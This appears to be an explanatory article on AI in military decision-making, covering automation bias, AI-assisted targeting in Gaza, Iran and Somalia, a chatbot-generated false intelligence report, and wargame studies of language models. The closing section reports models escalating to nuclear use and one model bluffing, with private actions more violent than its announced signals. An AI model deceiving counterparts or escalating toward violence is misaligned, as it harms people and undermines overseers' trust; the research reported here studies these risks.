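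By ignoring the labels, the cadets missed a chance to correct their own mistakes. In one series of videos, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. They often shot an unarmed person, and correct labels did not measurably reduce these errors. The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. The experiment, with 81 participants, may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

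Paul Lushenko, a scholar at the US Army War College, surveyed more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied in features such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed.

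On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers gave the most precise technologies an average of 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia also had the technology made little difference.

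Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but the evidence is indirect. The officers read about the Army adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war. Nobody asked them to weigh a machine's advice on whether to start or end that war. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level, and suggests that other researchers test strategic decisions directly. The descriptions they read also gave the number of civilians the technology had killed, which an officer can't know when the advice arrives.

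Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they act. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. An officer who distrusts a targeting tool may still accept its recommendations to meet a general's deadline for the target list.

The Patriot crews and the Israeli participants also faced different dangers. A Patriot crew that hesitated over a real missile could die, so it had a strong reason to believe the machine. The Israelis were deciding whether to accept the deaths of civilians, and hesitating put nobody in their own unit at risk. People may defer to a machine when delay is dangerous, but resist it when the danger comes from approving what it recommends. That explanation would fit both results, but none of these experiments tested it.

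### What a reviewer lets through

To compare the consequences of each kind of mistake, suppose software makes 1,000 targeting recommendations, 900 sound and 100 wrong, and a person reviews them all.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice approved | Sound advice rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 80 | 0 | 8.2% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 10 | 0 | 1.1% |
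| Catches 90% of errors but rejects a tenth of sound advice | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |

A human approves every strike in all four rows. The reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors adds little protection, because 80 wrong recommendations still get through. The reviewer in the last row stops as many errors as the one above, but also rejects 90 good recommendations.

The suspicious reviewer in the last row stops 70 more errors than the lax one who catches 20 per cent, but gives up 90 sound recommendations to do so. This is worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one (90 ÷ 70). The suspicious reviewer is clearly better if approving a wrong recommendation would mean firing a missile at a ferry, and rejecting a sound one would mean sinking a supply boat a day later. But if the advice is a warning about an incoming missile, rejecting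 it could lead to the loss of the ship.

An approval rate above 90 per cent doesn't by itself show whether officers are careless or the system is good. The lax reviewer approves 980 recommendations, the careful one 910 and the suspicious one 820. Even a careful reviewer can't catch some errors with only the system's own data. If the map is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab, checking the recommendation against the same map will seem to confirm it.

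### Why better software can weaken vigilance

Now suppose developers improve the software until only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the reviewer still catches 90 per cent of errors, one gets through. But if the reviewer has come to expect good advice and now catches only 20 per cent, eight get through, nearly as many as the ten that the careful reviewer missed when the software made ten times as many errors.

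There is some evidence that people do relax in this way. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, published in a medical informatics journal, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Relaxing is partly a reasonable response. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong will wonder whether the next check is worth a minute, especially when other work is waiting. The officer has also had little practice at recognising an error.

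Unreliable machines can dull people's attention too. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Its civilian operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and repeatedly overdosed the patient. With both reliable and unreliable machines, people stop checking because checking hardly ever changes what they do next.

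Officers are sometimes right to rely on the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. This advice makes sense because a launch is much the same each time, and the Navy can test the computer on that task. A program that identifies lorries may face a new landscape and an enemy trying to fool it, so its past record is a weaker reason to stop checking its results.

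### Losing skills and thinking alike

A person who leaves a task to a machine for long enough may also forget how to do it. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that automation had eroded the pilots' flying skills, although the many warnings also made it hard for them to understand what was happening. The pilots were trained professionals but civilians, and we can't tell from one crash how much skill they had lost.

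Philosophers have a similar worry about moral judgement. Dobos and colleagues describe Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who let a system make hard choices for them gradually lose the ability to make those choices themselves. An officer who has always accepted the software's estimate of civilian harm might struggle to decide how much harm is too much when the software is down. The idea is plausible because judgement seems to improve with practice, but it rests on argument rather than experiment.

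The evidence on large language models is newer and comes from general users, not military staffs. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports several studies from early 2026. Researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people who use the models spend less and less time checking the answers and rely on those answers even when they know they are wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

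These studies show how people behave while using a model, not whether they have lost a skill. To measure skill loss, an army could have officers write a plan without software, give half of them a planning tool for a year, and then test everyone without it again. Without such a test, nobody can say whether two years with a planning tool would make a staff lastingly worse at planning or just leave them out of practice for a week. Washington Technology found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring the tools' effects on its users.

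The models may also make people think more alike. Washington Technology describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper that argues the models reinforce dominant styles of reasoning and push out others. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, says the models favour the most likely answer, and so may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. He also says that when a model polishes a report, it removes clues about who wrote it. A general who knows that one analyst always expects the worst can allow for that, but not if every report reads the same.

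Suppose three intelligence officers each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the enemy's railway. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely entirely on the same model's draft, which has a 20 per cent chance of omitting the railway, the chance that all three miss it rises to 20 per cent. The true increase would be smaller, because even without AI, officers who attend the same schools and read the same doctrine are not fully independent. But the general would still receive three reports that agree, and could easily be more confident because of it.

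## What happened when armed forces relied on AI in Gaza and Iran?

In both Gaza and Iran, people approved the strikes, but software helped produce target lists so quickly that reviewers had little time to check each target. Israeli intelligence officers described approving some AI-suggested targets in about 20 seconds. In Iran, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a primary school that a US database still listed as a military site. Neither Israel nor the United States has published a full account, so most of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

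### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used a program called the Gospel to suggest buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, to suggest people to kill. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its target-generating software had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war. Before that, analysts had found about 50 a year.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. According to these officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. The army chose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant. Early in the war, the list of suspects reached about 37,000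 people. One officer recalled that police officers and civil-defence workers began to appear on the list when the army defined a militant more broadly.

The officers said the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. Commanders then let staff act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

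One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking only whether the target was male would not identify any of the men among them as errors.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person went home, and the air force often bombed the house. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant and, in several cases, more than 100 for a senior commander. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, crews routinely used unguided bombs on junior militants because these targets had low value, and some systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building. If software estimated 12 civilians in a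 house that held 25, an officer could unknowingly exceed a limit of 15.

The Israeli military denied much of this. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also said it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

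The directives and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because an army can require an independent check and still give its analysts 20 seconds to make it. Six officers' accounts aren't enough to establish how common the 20-second check was. That would require the system's logs, which could show how long analysts kept each target open and how often they rejected one.

### The rules commanders set

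Later reporting focused more on what commanders had allowed. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, on the first day of the war, Israel's high command had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could usually approve a strike only if they expected few or no civilian deaths. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had obeyed the law.

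On this view, Lavender was mostly a tool for carrying out a policy. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI was not the only cause of the civilian toll in Gaza, and looks at how the software interacted with existing military doctrine. Fortune similarly argues that people decide how much oversight to apply. For example, Lavender was reportedly 90 per cent accurate, and it was people rather than the software who decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable.

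The permissive rules also depended on the software, because an order allowing strikes on thousands of junior militants has little effect if analysts can find only 50 targets a year. Suppose a force hits 100 targets a week and kills an average of two civilians per strike, or 200 a week. If either software quadruples the number of targets or looser rules quadruple the average deaths per strike, the weekly total rises to 800. If both happen, it rises to 3,200, and there is no sensible way to divide those deaths between the software and the rules.

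The experiments that found no automation bias among Israeli personnel provide little evidence about this, because officers who receive hundreds of names and are ordered to keep up the pace have little chance to act on a preference for human sources.

### An old label at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The most detailed public account of why it was bombed is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that a series of small, preventable failures had led to the strike.

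The first failure was an out-of-date label for the school building. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

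The American record still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody changed the entry.

The age of the pictures may not fully explain why the school was hit. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have included the walls and the pitch, which commercial pictures showed a year earlier. Either the image was older than reported or people didn't recognise what it showed.

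One analyst did notice the changes, and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* adds that, according to a US official, the analyst had identified the building as a school. The people developing targets seven years later did not know this.

People assigned the label, and the military failed to connect its databases. AI did not cause any of these errors. Software might well have caught the mistake, since computer vision is especially good at finding changes between old and new satellite images. But a detection only helps if it reaches the record that planners use, and in this case even a person's correct answer never reached it.

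### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This demand left less time to finalise the target list. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days.

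Suppose 20 reviewers worked four 12-hour days on 1,000 targets. They would have about 58 minutes for each target, or less than 12 minutes for each of five stages of review. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that lack of time alone may not explain the error. Twelve minutes is enough for an internet search, and Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer would have seen no reason to search, because analysts had listed the site as military for years.

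CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained general alerts about intelligence that needed rechecking, and that senior commanders had set them aside before the strike (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unchecked.

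Setting the alerts aside was a human decision, and two of CNN's sources said the commanders made it for "expediency". It made some sense for analysts to update fixed sites last, since buildings don't move overnight as missile launchers can, but a building's occupants can change. Leaving those sites until last meant that a bigger opening strike relied on more of the old records.

The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing target lists and matching them to the aims of an operation. According to people involved in the inquiry, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

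AI most plausibly sped up the error by letting staff start with more targets. A slower staff might have had to start with fewer, and the school might not have been among them. If 1 per cent of the records were badly wrong, a force would expect one such error in 100 targets and ten in 1,000. But the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so a smaller attack might have included the site anyway. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell where the site ranked.

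### The people who might have noticed

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the target. According to The New Indian Express, Pentagon investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If each reviewer relied on the same record, the later approvals added little evidence beyond the first. For example, a lawyer can judge whether a naval base is a lawful target without learning that the building is no longer part of the base.

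Specialists can also check the intelligence itself in an optional step called target vetting. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

Civilian-protection specialists did not look at the site either. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. These teams map where civilians live and work, estimate who will be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people altogether. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts.

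*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes similar cuts at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Wes Bryant, who led those assessments until the cuts, told the Associated Press that the centre had also stopped updating no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date.

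These cuts were a policy choice, as was the decision to leave the remaining specialists out of the planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. It might not have saved the school, because specialists who consulted the same database would have seen the same label. But their job was to ask which civilians were near a target, and asking that about Minab would have given them a reason to look for a school. Other reviewers were mainly confirming that they had the right naval base.

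### The alarm that staff expected from Maven

The inquiry's clearest finding about AI was that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. It isn't clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting errors in it, and that there is no evidence that the software was to blame. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

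If Maven wasn't designed to give an alert, it may have worked as Palantir intended. The staff would still have made an error of omission, which is hard to guard against because a missing alert, unlike a wrong recommendation, gives an officer nothing to question. An officer who believes that Maven checks every record will assume that an unflagged target has been checked.

Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are hard to reconcile, because commanders who saw alerts and ignored them can't also have been waiting for the software to warn them. The accounts could both be right if they concern different people. For example, senior commanders may have known that the records were old, while staff further down the chain worked in Maven and saw no warning. The unreleased report might settle this, and so help show whether the military needs commanders who take alerts seriously, software that makes clear what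 it has not checked, or both.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore feasible, and it's reasonable to ask why the military did not require one before the war. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get such features in AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

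### The deaths and the unreleased report

Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security, a US law and policy website, describes three strikes on the compound. It says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second hit that room. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself. It also reports that teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and had begun calling parents to collect their children.

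Estimates of the dead range from about 156 to 182. Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 in total, although the Associated Press gives state media's total as 168. Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children.

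O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command then kept the report, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official said that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay was due to failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections. Bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

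The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month. President Trump has said of the Minab strike, "I don't think it was us." A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime.

The secrecy limits how much readers can rely on Bloomberg's findings. The officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry, but they spoke anonymously and may have chosen what to emphasise. For instance, an officer who approved the target might prefer to blame Maven, and a supporter of the software might blame the database instead. The facts about the building are more reliable because anyone can check the commercial satellite images.

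### An ordinary intelligence failure?

Many people with targeting experience think the Minab strike had little to do with AI. Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame, particularly the large workforce that gathers intelligence and builds target lists before a war. On this account, the site was on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software could have taken in far more information than the analysts did and might have prevented the strike. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably came from a common human mistake rather than new technology.

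Similar mistakes occurred in earlier American wars. The New York Times obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In Ramadi in 2015, forces bombed a building after seeing a man drag into it an "unknown heavy object" that was in fact a child.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, it was hard to fill the posts. That left fewer specialists to question the target lists that faster software would produce.

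The officials who spoke in March were right that the error began with an old label, but that doesn't explain how it got through every later check. They spoke months before Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had found too much reliance on AI. The demand for a huge first day of strikes, and the software that made it easier to prepare, left people with more old labels to act on and less time to question each one.

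Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it involves AI. This is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out the software as a contributing cause. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

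### Do these systems reduce civilian harm?

Supporters have a serious case that AI can help protect civilians. Software can search more images than people can, notice a shepherd that a tired analyst misses, and compare a target with maps, business listings and school records. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli military also says that its systems make strikes more precise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents both such hopes and the view that technology can't replace professional judgement. Albergotti compares the debate with the one about self-driving cars, in which one terrible crash can overshadow a better overall record.

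Researchers can compare crashes per mile for cars, but armed forces have published no comparable record for AI-assisted strikes. Supporters can therefore mostly cite what the systems can do and individual cases.

The best-known attempt at a comparison is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis with Airwars of American strikes in Somalia. Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years before and after.

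| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the additional strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

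The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven is about nine of the 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the 153. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly three times in ten. A few strikes with many victims can also change the average a lot. The figures don't show that Maven made strikes more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

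The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased civilian deaths even without Maven.

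Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, and the article's headline fits the evidence if read as a statement about timing. The article's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia is also sound. Katrina Manson's book reports that Maven's first models detected less than 30 per cent of objects correctly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had collected thousands of hours of drone video for the first round of training.

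Comparing different wars is even harder. In all three cases, armed forces started using the software, or started using it much more, at about the time that leaders relaxed the rules or cut the safeguards.

| | Somalia from December 2017 | Gaza from October 2023 | Iran from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the software | Detecting objects in drone video | Suggesting buildings and people | Combining intelligence and ranking targets |
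| Scale | 153 strikes in two years | Up to 37,000 people on one list | More than 1,000 targets in a day |
| Change in rules or safeguards | Looser standard of certainty, lower-level approval | Up to 20 civilians at risk per strike | Fewer civilian-protection staff |

The targets also differed. A bomb that hits a militant's home at night is likely to kill relatives, while one that hits a correctly identified radar station may kill no civilians. If an army switched from bombing homes to bombing radar stations in the year it bought new software, deaths per strike could fall sharply even if the software did nothing. After the opposite switch, deaths per strike could rise even if the software was excellent. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations by Arab journalists, which linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising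 strikes and the harm commanders could accept. Night-time strikes accounted for the largest share of casualties.

Counts of civilian deaths differ by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the American campaign there has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Five deaths over 18 years are too few to show any effect of new software.

Software can reduce civilian deaths per strike and still increase total deaths, so the choice of measure matters. Suppose it halves the average from 0.4 civilian deaths per strike to 0.2, but also lets a force carry out 400 strikes instead of 100. The total then doubles from 40 to 80. The extra strikes might save lives by ending the war sooner, but the long war in Iran and the two years of fighting in Gaza don't support this.

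A fair test would compare strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not. The war in Iran offers almost no such comparison, because Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to an opinion piece by Hudson. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes in Somalia used it.

For some strikes, even the military may not know whether AI played a part. In February 2024, American aircraft bombed targets in Iraq, and a senior official later said AI had helped find targets for the operation. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a civilian who died in those strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way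 of knowing".

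## Could AI advice push a crisis towards war?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, armed American personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and military aircraft were in the air. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, but the claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Officials discovered the mistake in time and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

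### A chatbot's answer in an official format

According to Ynetnews, the report began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with intercepted signals from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government.

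According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. They had some reason to, because a finished report used to be a sign that an analyst had spent hours finding and comparing sources and writing up the result. Software can now produce the same headings and careful tone for any claim in seconds, so the format is much weaker evidence of the work behind it.

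If the analyst had instead sent a plain note saying "I asked a chatbot about two items on the manifest, and it said they are parts for a nuclear weapon," any officer would probably have asked a weapons specialist to check the manifest before requesting aircraft. The formal report made the same claim but gave the officer no reason to consult a specialist.

Shortly before the boarding, officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Human judgement stopped the operation, but only after it was well under way. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. The check therefore depended on somebody deciding to make it. One source said this was not the only such error.

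Another source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, although a similar mistake in 1993 infuriated China without leading to fighting. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if somebody on either side had been killed.

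The public evidence is also thin. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The accounts of how dangerous the incident was and what caused it therefore rest on the four sources.

The incident began with a false warning, but AI advice could also make escalation more likely by leaving leaders less time to think or by recommending force too readily. These dangers can combine, because a leader who believes a false warning and has ten minutes to respond is poorly placed to question advice to strike first.

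### False warnings

The best-known false warning of the nuclear age involved much simpler software. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected and whether he believed it, and he told them it was a false alarm.

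Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right to doubt the warning, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, but he later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess.

All of Petrov's reasons came from outside the alarm. He knew roughly what an attack should look like, he knew the system's weaknesses, and he had another source to compare with the alarm. The commanders who read about the Chinese ship could not allow for a chatbot's weaknesses because they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

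A system that watches for rare attacks gives mostly false alarms. Suppose that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, even though the system is no more accurate than before. So officers are right to take warnings more seriously in a crisis. But a false warning is also most dangerous then, because the people who receive it are ready to believe it and have forces ready to act.

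Petrov's alarm came when relations with the United States were very bad, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. The report about the Chinese ship arrived during a war that American leaders had justified partly by the danger of an Iranian nuclear bomb. Commanders would probably have been more sceptical of the same report if it had been about a ship off Brazil.

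### Less time to think

Leaders need time to ask the kind of questions Petrov asked. When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, he and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. After several days of argument, he chose a naval blockade. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers ran to 43 hours. If Kennedy had needed to decide on the first day, he might well have ordered the air strike.

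Faster software could give leaders either more time or less. Suppose a president must respond to a warning within 30 minutes and the staff needs 20 of them to prepare options, which leaves 10 minutes to think. If software prepares the options in 2 minutes, the president has 28. But if the enemy uses similar software to prepare attacks faster, so that the president must respond within 10 minutes, only 8 are left to think, fewer than before either side had the software.

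Each side may also overestimate how fast the other is. Payne cites the scholar James Johnson, who argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from attacking each other. This is mostly theory, since nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which both sides relied on modern AI.

The ship incident is evidence of a more ordinary kind of time pressure. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. No enemy was forcing commanders to rush. A cargo ship is slow, so they probably had hours, if not days, to find out what was on board.

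### The first tests of whether models favour force

Researchers began testing language models as crisis decision-makers before armed forces had widely adopted them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

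Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people, which later studies have not done. They had 214 national security experts play a crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models were more aggressive in some respects, and their answers shifted with changes to the scenario. The models also behaved much the same whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor substitutes for a group of people who disagree.

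Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Their findings are useful as early warnings, but they can't establish how a current model would advise a general.

### Three models as nuclear leaders

Kenneth Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear superpowers. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

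At the start of a turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal, announcing what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's choice first. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

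Payne measured bluffing by separating signals from actions. GPT-5.2 and Claude did what they had announced in about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini in half. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions usually matched its signals. At the middle levels of the escalation ladder, which began to involve nuclear weapons, its actions were more violent than its signals 70 per cent of the time.

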